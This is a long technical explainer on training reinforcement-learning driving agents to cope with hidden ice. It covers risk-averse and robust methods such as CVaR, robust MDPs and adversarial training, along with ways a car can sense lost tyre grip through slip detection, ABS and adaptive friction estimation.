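Real ice collects on bridges and in shaded bends, so drivers can tell where to expect it. In the game, every part of a track is equally likely to freeze, so the risk of ice gives the agent no reason to drive more slowly in one place than another. The physics is also simple. Tang's code caps the combined braking and cornering force on each wheel, as the friction circle requires, but the cap stays the same when the car's weight shifts forwards under braking or sideways in a bend.

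The scores also depend heavily on how the researchers tuned the learning method. Domain randomisation averaged 341 in the 2021 study, which used the same Formula 1 circuits without any ice, and 581 in the later experiment with some ice. Jiang and colleagues had changed several settings in between, including the learning rate, which probably explains most of the difference. That difference of 240 points is much larger than the 37-point gap between domain randomisation and the best method at the true ice rate.

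The researchers chose the new settings by testing agents on three of the 20 Formula 1 tracks, with 20% ice, so those three were not completely fresh tests, although no agent trained on them. This choice is unlikely to have favoured SAMPLR, because the main settings were those that worked best for domain randomisation. The replay methods were also at a disadvantage because they learned from only half of their episodes and used the rest to look for new tracks. SAMPLR therefore achieved its results with half as many network updates as domain randomisation.

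### Replications and newer tests

No one seems to have independently replicated the icy experiment. Jiang's 2023 thesis reports the same results. A public copy of the research group's code, *Dual Curriculum Design*, contains the Formula 1 tracks but lists neither SAMPLR nor a version with ice. Setting a tile's friction to zero in Tang's copy of the standard game would not be enough to recreate the experiment, because the physics code sets a wheel's minimum grip to its grip on grass, which is 60% of its grip on the road.

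Later researchers have used the tracks for other purposes. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) varied the curves of the training tracks and found that a curriculum performed better on the Formula 1 circuits when it favoured tracks for their unfamiliarity as well as their high regret. This supports using curricula for difficult track shapes, but it is not evidence about hidden ice.

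Researchers have tested parts of the problem in more realistic simulators. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020), a network learned from a person who drove at 8 m/s in the middle of the lane in the CARLA simulator. When the researchers cut the friction to zero on part of the road, the network steered the car out of its lane. One would expect this from an agent that had copied good driving and never practised a recovery, but it is a single demonstration.

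*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) hides friction from agents during training. The researchers added a grip limit after early agents took sharp curves at impossible speeds. Each vehicle has its own friction coefficient, drawn uniformly from 0.7 to 1.3, and a car that enters a bend too fast runs wide. The range includes nothing close to ice, and the car with the most grip can take a given bend only about 36% faster than the car with the least. Friction also does not drop suddenly at a particular place on the road, because the coefficient belongs to the vehicle.

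*SceneFactory* (2026) compared two driving agents. One had trained partly on wet roads and received weather information, while the other had trained only on dry roads and received none. On a moderately wet road with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.86, both completed about 78% of their drives, but the informed agent's conflicts were less severe. On average, the hardest braking it would have needed to avoid a crash was 27.8 m/s², compared with 58.7 m/s² for the other agent. Both figures far exceed the 8.4 m/s² that the tyres could supply, so they are better read as a measure of how dangerous the closest encounters were than as actual braking. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the weather information and how much from practice on wet roads.

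A newer simulator, *SceneFactory-3D* (2026), lets friction vary from place to place and calculates the forces on each wheel. It can repeat a traffic scene with the same vehicles and controllers while changing only the road. Across 21 combinations of friction and slope, every controller completed a smaller share of its tasks when friction was lower, and lower friction also affected vehicles outside the altered lane. A researcher could use such a simulator to place hidden ice in realistic patches and see how it affects surrounding traffic, which the racing game leaves out.

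## What does it cost to prepare for the worst case?

An agent that maximises its average return will accept an occasional crash if driving fast brings enough reward the rest of the time. SAMPLR corrects the probabilities that such an agent trains on, but it still averages over them. Other methods give bad outcomes more weight, or assume that the road may be worse than it appears from the data. These methods usually make the car slower, by an amount that depends largely on a setting the designer chooses.

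### One bend, three speeds

Suppose the 50 m bend from the earlier examples can be dry, frosty or covered in clear ice, all of which look the same on camera. The agent can drive through at 7, 12 or 18 m/s. Only 7 m/s is safe on ice, 7 and 12 m/s are safe on frost, and all three speeds are safe on a dry road. The shares and returns below are invented.

| Surface | Share of drives | Return at 7 m/s | Return at 12 m/s | Return at 18 m/s |
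|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (μ = 0.8) | 97% | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Frost (μ = 0.3) | 2% | 0 | 6 | −100 |
| Clear ice (μ = 0.1) | 1% | 0 | −100 | −200 |

The average return is 5.7 at 18 m/s, 4.94 at 12 m/s and 0 at 7 m/s. An agent that maximises the average therefore drives at 18 m/s and leaves the road on three drives in 100.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, define it for costs. For a return R, the same definition reads

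CVaR_α(R) = max over w of { w − (1/α) · E[max(w − R, 0)] }.

The best w is the return at the edge of the worst fraction α of drives. At 12 m/s with α = 20%, that return is 6. The 1% of drives that meet ice return 106 less, so the CVaR is 6 − (0.01 × 106)/0.2 = 0.7. Averaging the worst 20 drives in 100 gives the same answer, since they consist of one loss of 100 and 19 gains of 6. CVaR equals the ordinary average when α is 1 and approaches the worst outcome as α approaches 0.

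A simpler rule would use only the return at the edge of the worst 5%. With the sign reversed for costs, banks call this measure value at risk. At 18 m/s, only 3% of drives end badly, so that return is +10 and the rule would not account for any of the crashes. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) notes that international banking supervisors changed their guidelines in 2014 to replace value at risk with CVaR.

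### The worst dynamics in a set

CVaR guards against bad luck when the odds are known. A *robust Markov decision process* deals with odds that may be wrong. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines the problem as

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

P is the set of probabilities that describe how the world responds to the agent's actions, and R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under P. The *uncertainty set* 𝒫 contains every P the designer considers plausible. The agent looks for the policy whose lowest expected return across 𝒫 is highest.

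The table applies these criteria and two others to the bend. In one row, a hostile opponent chooses the speed on one drive in ten, which is a simple case of the action-robust training described below.

| Criterion | 7 m/s | 12 m/s | 18 m/s | Best speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 18 m/s |
| Average, with an opponent choosing the speed on 10% of drives | 0 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 18 m/s |
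| CVaR, worst 50% | 0 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 12 m/s |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0 | 0.7 | −11.5 | 12 m/s |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0 | −15.2 | −76 | 7 m/s |
| Robust, chance of ice up to 2% | 0 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 12 m/s |
| Robust, chance of ice up to 10% | 0 | −4.6 | −13.2 | 7 m/s |
| Robust, any μ from 0.3 to 0.8 | 0 | 6 | −100 | 12 m/s |
| Robust, any μ from 0.1 to 0.8 | 0 | −100 | −200 | 7 m/s |

An α of 5% leads to the same speed here as the strictest criterion in the table, though 5% may sound moderate. The robust criterion can give any of the three speeds, depending on which probabilities of ice are in its set. For example, if the chance of ice can be at most 1%, the best speed is 18 m/s.

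Grand-Clément suggests building the set from data, by letting each probability differ from its observed frequency by a margin that shrinks with more observations. Suppose the designer uses 95% confidence intervals for the chance of ice and leaves frost at 2%. After 50 recorded drives without ice, the chance could still be as high as 7%, and the robust agent takes the bend at 7 m/s. With 10 icy drives in 1,000, the upper limit is 1.8% and the best speed is 12 m/s. With 100 in 10,000, the limit is 1.2% and the agent drives at 18 m/s, the same speed as the agent that maximises the average. The robust agent therefore becomes less cautious as the designer collects more data. If the set contains the friction values themselves, the agent stays just as cautious, because more data can't rule out ice on a cold morning.

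Chow and colleagues prove that CVaR is itself a robust criterion. Averaging the worst half of outcomes gives the same value as letting an opponent make any sequence of events up to twice as likely. That is why driving at 12 m/s scores 3.9 both over the worst 50% of outcomes and when the chance of ice can be as high as 2%, double the true rate.

### Why worst-case policies become timid

A robust agent gives no weight to how unlikely the worst member of its set is. In the earlier speed-choice example, an agent with a belief about the day sped up after four ice-free sections. If the set contains simply "an icy day" and "a dry day", a robust agent never speeds up. Fast driving loses heavily on an icy day, so any policy that might drive fast does worse in that case than one that always drives slowly. An icy day would produce 50 ice-free sections in a row only once in 70,000 times, but the robust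 agent would still drive slowly after them. It saves nothing per drive, compared with about 91 units for the agent with a belief. (In the bend, minimax regret would also choose 7 m/s.)

Caution also compounds over a drive. To make robust problems solvable, researchers usually assume *rectangularity*, which lets the worst dynamics be chosen independently in each state. Suppose the true chance of ice is 1% at each of two bends, independently, and the set allows up to 5%. The chance of ice on both then rises from 1 in 10,000 to 25 in 10,000. Over ten bends, the chance that all are icy rises almost ten-million-fold. Chow and colleagues call this assumption very conservative. Their CVaR opponent has one budget for the whole drive, so a budget of five can multiply the chance of ice on both bends by at most five, to 5 in 10,000.

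*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that rectangularity also removes the need for memory, since policies that look only at the current state are good enough. A car planning under this assumption learns nothing about the eleventh bend from good grip on the first ten. Without rectangularity, memory can matter a great deal. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the agent does not know which is which. Without memory, it can guarantee being right only half of the time, but if it remembers the result of its first try, it can be right from then on. At a discount factor of 0.9, memory raises the guaranteed return from 2.4 to 4.3. However, robust problems without rectangularity are in general NP-hard.

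If the set is very large, the estimated odds stop mattering. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) studies sets of all distributions within a Kullback–Leibler divergence δ of the estimate. Once δ reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest probability in the model, the worst case puts all the probability on the worst next state. With a 1% chance of ice, this happens at a δ of 4.6. The agent in the bend would already slow to 7 m/s at a δ of about 0.05. Few designers could choose between these two values for a winter road by intuition.

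*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) compares an ordinary method with a robust one on a slippery grid of 4 × 6 squares. The ordinary method learned the shortest path to the goal, which risked breaking a safety constraint if the agent slipped. The robust method learned a longer path that stayed safe.

### Training against an opponent

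Nobody can list every plausible P for a car driven from camera images. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a second learning agent, whose reward is the first agent's loss. With π as the driver's policy and ν as the opponent's, the aim is

max over π of min over ν of R(π, ν).

The opponent pushes on chosen points of the robot's body. Training alternates between improving the agent with the opponent held fixed and improving the opponent with the agent held fixed. The opponent's maximum force corresponds to α in CVaR, because a stronger opponent makes the agent train on worse outcomes. Pinto and colleagues warn that too strong an opponent makes learning unstable and can prevent the agent from completing its task.

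They trained 50 policies for each of several simulated robots. When they changed the friction after training, ordinary policies lost much of their reward, and those trained against an opponent lost less. Training against an opponent did not reduce performance under normal conditions. The best policy trained this way scored 7% more than the best ordinary one on a running robot, 8% more on a walking one, and about the same on three others, so ordinary training had evidently left room for improvement. In the bend, by contrast, the car already does as well as physics allows at every speed, so more caution has to reduce performance under normal conditions.

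Pinto and colleagues treat a change in friction as an extra force, which only partly matches the effect of ice. When a 1,500 kg car takes the icy bend at 15 m/s, the missing grip is equivalent to an outward push of about 5,300 newtons. But ice exerts no such push on a car that is driving straight ahead, whereas the opponent used in training can push at any time. An agent trained this way may therefore prepare for dangers that ice does not pose. Pinto and colleagues also suggest letting the opponent change the friction directly, which would suit a car better.

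Later work has tried to limit the opponent. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the opponent can learn faster than the agent and become too aggressive. In a driving test in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), policies trained by Pinto and colleagues' method earned about the same rewards under attack as ordinary policies. A policy trained against an opponent whose goals were not exactly opposed to its own had no failures in that test. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) also use goals that are not exact opposites. Their opponent concentrates on causing safety failures such as collisions, while the driver balances safety against efficiency. One likely advantage is that the opponent gains nothing by merely delaying the car.

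An early driving study combined an opponent with an explicit dislike of risk. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents from images on a speedway in the racing simulator TORCS. The network made ten estimates of the value of each action, and the driver chose actions by

average estimate − 0.1 × variance of the ten estimates.

The variance measures how much the estimates disagree, so it is high in situations the agent has little experience of. The opponent added the variance term instead of subtracting it, which drew it towards those situations. The opponent took one action after every ten by the driver. Each step spent damaged or stuck incurred a penalty of −2.5, and the table gives the average total penalty per drive.

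| Training | No interference | Random interference | Trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one value estimate | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Random interference | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Random interference, risk-averse | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Opponent | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Opponent, both with the risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Random interference hardly prepared the agents for a deliberate opponent, even with the risk term. The impressive result in the last row comes from a test against the kind of opponent those agents had trained with. That opponent could only misuse the car's controls, and the road's grip never changed. When Pan and colleagues included the opponent from the start of training, the driver earned no rewards, so they waited 550,000 steps before introducing it.

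Training directly for CVaR has a similar problem with early learning, because it ignores all but the worst drives. In a game from *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent follows an erratic car that brakes hard in 0.2% of its decisions, which amounts to about 4% of episodes. A standard CVaR method failed to produce a reasonable policy and ended with a worse CVaR than training for the average did. An agent trained with the paper's improved method learned to keep a longer distance from the car and to use the throttle and brakes less.

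### Interference with the controls

*Action-robust* training limits the opponent to the agent's own controls. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, propose two versions. Write β for the opponent's share of control (the paper calls it α). In the first version, the opponent takes over completely with probability β at each step. In the second, the car always carries out a blend,

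a = (1 − β) × agent's action + β × opponent's action.

In both versions the agent maximises its expected return against the worst-case opponent. Tessler and colleagues prove that the first version is a robust Markov decision process in which β determines the uncertainty set, so the designer only has to choose β. The best values of β for a one-legged hopping robot were 0.1 to 0.15. In a pole-balancing task the robust agent did worse than the ordinary one, possibly because the opponent was too strong.

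In the bend, the first version does not change the agent's choice of speed, because the opponent's share of the drives turns out the same whatever the agent chooses. Training with it helps only over longer drives, where the agent can avoid places in which one bad action would be disastrous. The second version makes the agent leave a margin. If β is 0.1 and the opponent asks for 18 m/s, a car that must stay below 12.1 m/s has to aim for at most 11.5 m/s.

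Neither version models ice closely, because an icy patch can take away control for several decisions in a row. If the agent makes a decision every 0.16 seconds, a patch that lasts 0.8 seconds covers five of them. An opponent with a 10% chance of taking control at each decision would control all five only once in 100,000 attempts. *Taming the Adversary* judges the approach better suited to uncertain actions than to lasting changes in how the vehicle moves, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the approach cannot cover every kind of worst case.

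Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie (2025), in *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, applied the blended version to lane keeping in the CARLA simulator, with β = 0.1. They trained agents at a friction coefficient of 0.6, with artificial snowflakes and missing lane markings, and tested them at 0.5 on 50 random routes.

| Agent | Typical distance from lane centre (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.42 m |
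| Action-robust | 0.34 m |
| Action-robust with memory | 0.27 m |
| Action-robust with visual attention, directly from images | 0.23 m |

Action-robust training reduced the error by about a fifth, and memory by another fifth. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), notes that networks with memory can detect a change in how the environment responds. This may explain part of the gain from memory.

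The study is weaker evidence about hidden ice. A drop in friction from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the highest safe speed in a bend by only 9%, and all the agents had already practised on a fairly slippery road. Aghdasian and colleagues do not report speeds or crash rates for these tests, so the robust agents may have stayed closer to the centre partly by driving more slowly. The researchers also trained agents further on real drives and tested them in a small robot car on oil patches. The version with attention followed the path more steadily than the one with memory, but they did not test an ordinary agent in the robot car.

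### Slower laps on a real track

Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, measured the trade-off between speed and safety on a physical model car. They trained policies in simulation and tested them on an indoor track 17 m long and 1 m wide. In each training episode, they multiplied the friction by a random factor with an average of 1 and a standard deviation σ of 0, 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. For each value of σ, they ran the car for 20 laps on the real track and measured how far it strayed beyond the edge and for how long.

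As σ grew, laps tended to become slower and the off-track error fell. Also randomising the car's mass, weight distribution and other properties slowed the laps further but increased off-track error compared with randomising friction alone, so slower policies were not always safer. Czechmanowski and colleagues explain that because their policy has no record of past actions and no memory, it cannot identify which version of the car it is driving and has to drive in a way that suits them all.

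They chose σ = 0.02 as a reasonable compromise. The table compares the policy with this setting to an expert human driver and to a conventional controller, which plans ahead using a fixed model of the car and its tyres.

| Driver | Average lap | Off-track error per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, σ = 0.02 | 5.77 s | 0.0022 m·s |
| Conventional controller | 5.80 s | 0.0008 m·s |
| Human expert | 5.94 s | 0.0197 m·s |

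Training maximised these policies' average return, with a penalty for leaving the track, rather than their worst-case return. Uncertainty about grip still slowed them down. However, even the widest setting kept friction within 20% of normal in about 95% of episodes. Preparing for a 20% loss of grip means cornering about 11% more slowly, whereas preparing for ice, with an eighth of the normal grip, means cornering 65% more slowly. The experiment supports the direction of the trade-off, but preparing for ice would require a much larger loss of speed.

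### How much caution is worth paying for?

Majumdar and Pavone argue for looking beyond the average, and ask whether passengers would be happy to hear that their car does not crash on average. They warn that simply raising the penalty for a crash easily turns into "cost function hacking" and can produce irrational behaviour. They propose six rules that any sensible measure of risk should satisfy, and CVaR satisfies all of them. Under one rule, an option that is never worse than another must not count as riskier. Scoring options by their average return minus a multiple of the variance can break this rule. If one option always earns 0 and another earns 0 or 10 with equal chances, the second has an average of 5 and a variance of 25. With a weight of 0.3 on the variance, it scores −2.5, which is below the first option's score of 0.

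They are equally critical of the opposite extreme, since a car that had to rule out every crash "would never leave the garage". Too much caution can also be dangerous on the road. Suppose a car slows to 7 m/s because there might be ice, while the traffic behind it travels at 20 m/s. On a dry road, a following driver who takes one second to react needs a gap of about 24 m to avoid hitting the slower car. If there is ice, the gap has to be about 99 m, and the following driver cannot see the ice either. A worst-case calculation that includes only the car's own grip leaves out this danger.

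The bend suggests that part of the disagreement is about how heavily to penalise a crash. Over 100 drives, slowing from 12 to 7 m/s gives up 594 units of reward to avoid one crash with a penalty of 100. If the designer believes the slower speed is right, the penalty was probably too low. Raising all the crash penalties by just over a quarter would make even an agent that maximises the average choose 12 m/s, and raising them sixfold would make it choose 7 m/s. Stating the penalty openly makes it easier for others to dispute.

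When the odds themselves are in doubt, a higher penalty does not help, but a modest uncertainty set built from data is clearly justified. CVaR is easier to defend when the odds are known but an operator cannot absorb a rare disaster, for example because one serious crash could end the service. Neither argument justifies planning for the worst imaginable road on every drive.

Better information would help more than any of these adjustments. An agent given the surface type before each bend would drive at 18 m/s on dry road, 12 m/s on frost and 7 m/s on ice, and would earn 9.8 units per drive without crashing. The best agent that cannot tell the surfaces apart earns 5.7 units per drive and crashes on 3% of its drives.

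## Can a car feel the loss of grip soon enough to adapt?

A car's motion can reveal ice before its camera images do. If the car in the earlier example takes the 50 m bend at 15 m/s and reaches clear ice with μ = 0.1, its sideways acceleration drops from 4.5 to 0.98 m/s² once all four tyres are on the ice. An accelerometer registers the change almost immediately. In the first tenth of a second the car strays only about 2 cm from its line, too little to notice in an image. After half a second it has strayed 44 cm.

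On a straight road at constant speed, the same accelerometer would show almost no sign of ice, because the car needs hardly any grip. Whether a car can detect ice in time therefore depends on how much grip its tyres are using when it reaches the ice.

### What the wheels and body reveal

Most modern cars already have the sensors needed to detect a loss of grip. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) lists satellite positioning, accelerometers, a gyroscope that measures how fast the car rotates, and sensors for wheel speed, steering angle and engine torque. A mismatch between a wheel's speed and the car's speed shows that the tyre is slipping. If the car rotates less than it should for its steering angle, the front is sliding, and if it rotates more, the rear is sliding.

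Oeltjen and colleagues built a slip detector on this principle for a model racing car one-tenth the size of a real one. From the commanded speed v, the steering angle δ and the distance L between the axles, it calculates how fast the car should be rotating:

expected rotation rate = v · tan(δ) / L.

The detector reports a slip when the measured rotation differs from this by more than a threshold, or when the measured speed differs too much from the commanded speed. In 56 runs over tile, cardboard and acrylic, it detected all 148 slips and gave two false alarms, both after the car had touched a wall.

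On average, its detections differed by 0.4 to 0.6 seconds from when a person watching the video first saw the car slide. Part of that difference may come from the labelling, since a viewer can notice a slip after it starts. A real car at 20 m/s would travel about 10 m in half a second. The test surfaces also had friction coefficients between 0.69 and 1.02, so none was nearly as slippery as ice.

### Why dry and icy roads feel alike in gentle driving

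A tyre needs some slip to produce any force. At first the force depends mainly on the stiffness of the rubber, and the road's grip starts to matter only as the tyre gets closer to its limit. The brush model, which treats the tread as a row of flexible bristles, shows this clearly. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction*, use a version of it to estimate grip. For a tyre braking in a straight line, it gives

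F = Kκ − K²κ²/(3μF_z) + K³κ³/(27μ²F_z²),

where κ is the size of the slip ratio, K the tyre's stiffness and F_z the load. The first term does not contain μ at all, and at small slip the other two are tiny. The formula holds until κ reaches 3μF_z/K. Beyond that the whole contact patch slides, and in this model the force stays at μF_z.

The next table applies the formula to a tyre whose stiffness is 20 times its load. The last column shows how much the wheel's rim speed would differ between the two surfaces at 20 m/s.

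| Braking | Slip on dry road (μ = 0.8) | Slip on ice (μ = 0.1) | Difference in wheel speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s² | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.001 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.26% | 0.31% | 0.011 m/s |
| 0.9 m/s² | 0.47% | 0.80% | 0.067 m/s |
| 2.0 m/s² | 1.1% | Beyond the limit | Large |

To measure slip, the car must also know its true speed over the ground. In Ojala's simulations, the satellite speed signal has a typical error of 0.1 m/s, which is larger than the difference in any of the first three rows. Averaging reduces this error if the car has time to take enough readings. A car at 20 m/s crosses a 15 m patch of ice in 0.75 seconds. If it could average 75 independent readings in that time, the error would fall to about 0.012 m/s, enough to recognise the ice when braking at 0.9 m/s² but not at 0.2 m/s².

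The table assumes that the tyre is equally stiff on both surfaces. In reality, the early slope of the curve varies somewhat with the road, and engineers have tried to infer grip from it. Ojala warns that estimates of the slope are noisy and do not always correspond to the available friction. Temperature, tyre wear and tyre pressure also affect the slope.

### How hard must the tyres work?

Engineers use the word *excitation* for acceleration, braking or cornering strong enough for the car's response to reveal the available grip. Goblirsch, Ruhland and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data*, studied how much a program needs in order to reconstruct the whole force curve. They used the Magic Formula, a widely used equation fitted to tyre measurements:

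y = D sin(C arctan(Bx − E(Bx − arctan Bx))).

Here x is the slip and y the force. D sets the peak force, B the stiffness, C the general shape and E the curvature. Near zero slip, the slope of the curve is B × C × D, so measurements there give only the product of the three. Their simulated tyre had B = 15, C = 2 and D = 1.5, which gives a slope of 45. A tyre with the same C but B = 30 and D = 0.75 has the same slope and half the grip.

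Goblirsch and colleagues added noise to points from the simulated curve and fitted the formula to different parts of it. When they used only data up to 2% slip, the fitted curve rose far above the true peak, so a car relying on it would have overestimated its grip. Data up to 8% slip covered the peak and gave a good estimate of it, but the fit was still wrong for a sliding tyre. Of the curves they plotted, only the one fitted to data up to 75% slip described the whole range. These percentages are specific to this tyre, and a tyre on ice reaches its limit at much smaller slip.

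Even racing may not make the tires slip enough for a full estimate of grip. In data from three runs of a driverless race car in Abu Dhabi, neither axle slid fully, so the researchers recommended taking the curvature from the literature or a test bench. Their method also reports its own uncertainty, which stayed high until the data included the peak. An agent could use this uncertainty to avoid treating a guess about grip as a measurement.

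Ojala simulated programs that make this mistake. The car accelerated, braked and steered sharply over patches with different friction. Several versions of a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's motion and corrects the prediction with each measurement, estimated μ during the drive. Ojala's own method, FrictionMap, worked from the recording afterwards, so it could use both earlier and later measurements to reconstruct the motion. It kept only moments with more than about 15% slip and fitted a smooth curve through the highest friction values along the route.

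| Method | Average error in μ | How often the stated one-standard-deviation range contained the true μ (ideally 68%) |
|---|---|---|
| During the drive, learning from all data | 0.26–0.29 | 8–38% |
| During the drive, ignoring data with too little slip | 0.10–0.14 | 88–90% |
| FrictionMap, after the drive | 0.05 | 75% |

The filters that used all the data had large errors and greatly understated their uncertainty. Ignoring uninformative moments cut the error by about half or more. Still, an average error of 0.10 is as large as the friction coefficient of slippery ice, and Ojala expects FrictionMap to do worse in ordinary driving, where tyres rarely reach their limit. FrictionMap's more accurate estimates also come too late for the car that made the recording, although they could help the next one.

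### Recognising a snowy road while cruising

Machine learning can find patterns in the sensor signals that the simple force curve leaves out, such as vibrations and rapid changes in wheel speed. Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026) tested this in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, a study by the tyre maker Goodyear and the University of Illinois. They drove an electric car with winter tyres for about 20 hours on dry or damp roads and 10 hours on snow or ice. They used an optical sensor to label the surface, then checked whether two programs could recognise it from ordinary car signals during steady driving.

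One program used four hand-chosen features, including the ratio of driven to undriven wheel speeds and how quickly slip changed, over 4-second windows. The other was a neural network that took 13 raw signals over 2-second windows. On the test data, the first program recognised 92% of slippery windows and misjudged 2% of grippy ones, while the neural network recognised 89% and misjudged about 1%.

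Both programs would probably do worse on new roads than those results suggest. Each 4-second window began 0.1 seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring windows shared 3.9 seconds of data, and the researchers divided individual windows between training and testing. With 70% of windows used for training, a random split would leave about 91% of test windows with at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. They also tested both programs on separate drives and report that the programs mostly recognised the surface correctly, but give no error rates. The neural network sometimes reported snow on dry roads when the car accelerated or braked.

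False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when slippery roads are rare. If 1% of the road a car covers is slippery, an alarm from the first program would be right only about 32% of the time, and one from the neural network about 44%. Even so, either alarm would raise the agent's estimate of the risk that the road is slippery more than thirtyfold, which is a good reason to slow down.

The delay is a bigger problem for isolated ice. To stop the output from flickering, the system combines its last 30 results, which delays detection by about 3 seconds. A car at 20 m/s travels 60 m in that time, so it would already be well past a 15 m patch. Its time on the patch would also fill less than a fifth of a 4-second window. The study excluded wet roads, slush and changes of surface, and it did not report results for ice separately from snow. An agent could use the method to recognise a snowy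 road in time to slow down for a bend further along, but not to detect that it has just driven onto a patch of clear ice.

### Anti-lock brakes and stability control

Some safety systems respond much faster because they do not need to identify the surface. An anti-lock braking system detects when a wheel is slowing down faster than the car could, which means it is about to lock. The system then releases and reapplies the brake on that wheel many times a second. This keeps the slip near the value that gives the most force and lets the tyre keep steering.

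On the tyre that Goblirsch and colleagues simulated, a locked wheel produces only 45% of the peak force, so a car sliding on locked wheels would need about 2.2 times the shortest possible distance to stop. The difference varies with the tyre and the road.

Electronic stability control compares the car's rotation with the rotation expected from the steering angle. If the rear begins to slide outwards, the system can brake the outer front wheel to turn the car back. If the front slides wide, it can brake the inner rear wheel to help the car turn. The system works the same way on ice, gravel or wet leaves, without a camera or a stored value of the friction coefficient μ.

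Neither system can add grip. From 20 m/s on ice, even perfect anti-lock brakes could not shorten the 204 m stopping distance calculated earlier. In the icy bend, stability control may stop the car from spinning, but the car will still slide wide. According to Hariharan and colleagues, current automatic emergency braking systems use dry-road friction to calculate when to brake, to avoid false alarms, so they brake far too late on ice.

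*Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments*, discussed earlier, showed that an agent that has only images can learn something like anti-lock braking. The paper suggests the agent picks up indirect signs of wheel locking. Locked wheels lower its reward, so it learns to ease off the brake. On a public road, wheel sensors are safer because they detect a locking wheel before the car has moved far enough for the image to change.

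Stability control also does little once a car is far into a slide. Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, point out that stability control is designed to prevent a loss of control, while rally drivers can regain control by drifting, using throttle and steering to guide the sliding car. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated model car, first to race and then to return to stable driving in a straight lane. They tested it from 294 out-of-control starting states, many of them far more extreme than any in its recovery training.

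The learned policy recovered from 109 of these states, compared with 38 for a steering-only path follower and 43 for a controller that planned ahead with a simplified tyre model. Training on racing first also produced a better policy than training on recovery alone. On a physical model car, the learned policy did better than the path follower from all three starting states tested. From the hardest state, it recovered half of the time, while the path follower never recovered.

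The absolute success rates mean little because Ilie and colleagues widened the range of starting states until no controller could recover from the most extreme ones. They did not compare the policy with a production stability control system or test it on ice. The policy received accurate measurements of the car's motion, including its sideways motion, which ordinary cars have to estimate. The experiment supports teaching an agent to handle slides through practice, but a car still needs some grip to recover.

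### Adjusting the estimate of grip during a drive

An *adaptive* controller estimates μ during the drive and adjusts the car's speed to suit. Zhou and colleagues, at Purdue University, built one with two layers. The upper layer plans the fastest safe path and speed 50 times a second, using the current estimate of μ. The lower layer runs 200 times a second, keeping the car close to the planned speed and updating the estimate by comparing the force at the rear wheels with their slip.

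This comparison goes wrong when a tyre reaches its limit, because the method relies on a model of tyres that are not yet sliding. A monitor therefore checks how much extra force each bit of extra slip produces, and flags the tyre as near its limit if the increase is too small. The controller then stops learning from the data and lowers its estimate of grip in steps, because a sudden drop could leave the planner with no feasible path if the car were already going faster than the new limit allowed.

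In a detailed simulation of a 2,411 m track, Zhou and colleagues compared this controller with three that used a fixed μ. The first 23 m had μ = 1.0, the next 437 m had 0.3, and later sections ranged from 0.4 to 0.8.

| Assumed μ | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.0 throughout | Crashed 200 m from the start |
| 0.6 throughout | Crashed 262 m from the start |
| 0.3 throughout | Finished the lap in 202.7 s |
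| Adaptive, starting at 1.0 | Finished the lap in 153.2 s |

The adaptive car took 24% less time than the cautious one and stayed about as close to its intended path. It started with the same assumption as the car that crashed first, so its correction came soon enough. The cautious car had the advantage of a fixed value that exactly matched the most slippery section.

However, a long slippery stretch is a relatively easy test. The two cars that crashed did so 177 and 239 m after the grip dropped, so the adaptive car had time to detect the change. At the same average speed, it would cross a 15 m patch in about a second, and if it did not brake or accelerate much, it would get little information about the grip there. The simulation also included no surface as slippery as real clear ice, and the controller could not lower its grip estimate below 0.2.

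The estimate must also be very accurate for the car to drive at the limit of grip. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier tests in which a path-following car needed to know μ to within about 2%. If the true value is 0.30 and the estimate is 0.35, the car will take a bend about 8% too fast. A car that leaves a generous margin can tolerate this error, but it gives up some of the speed that adaptation was supposed to recover.

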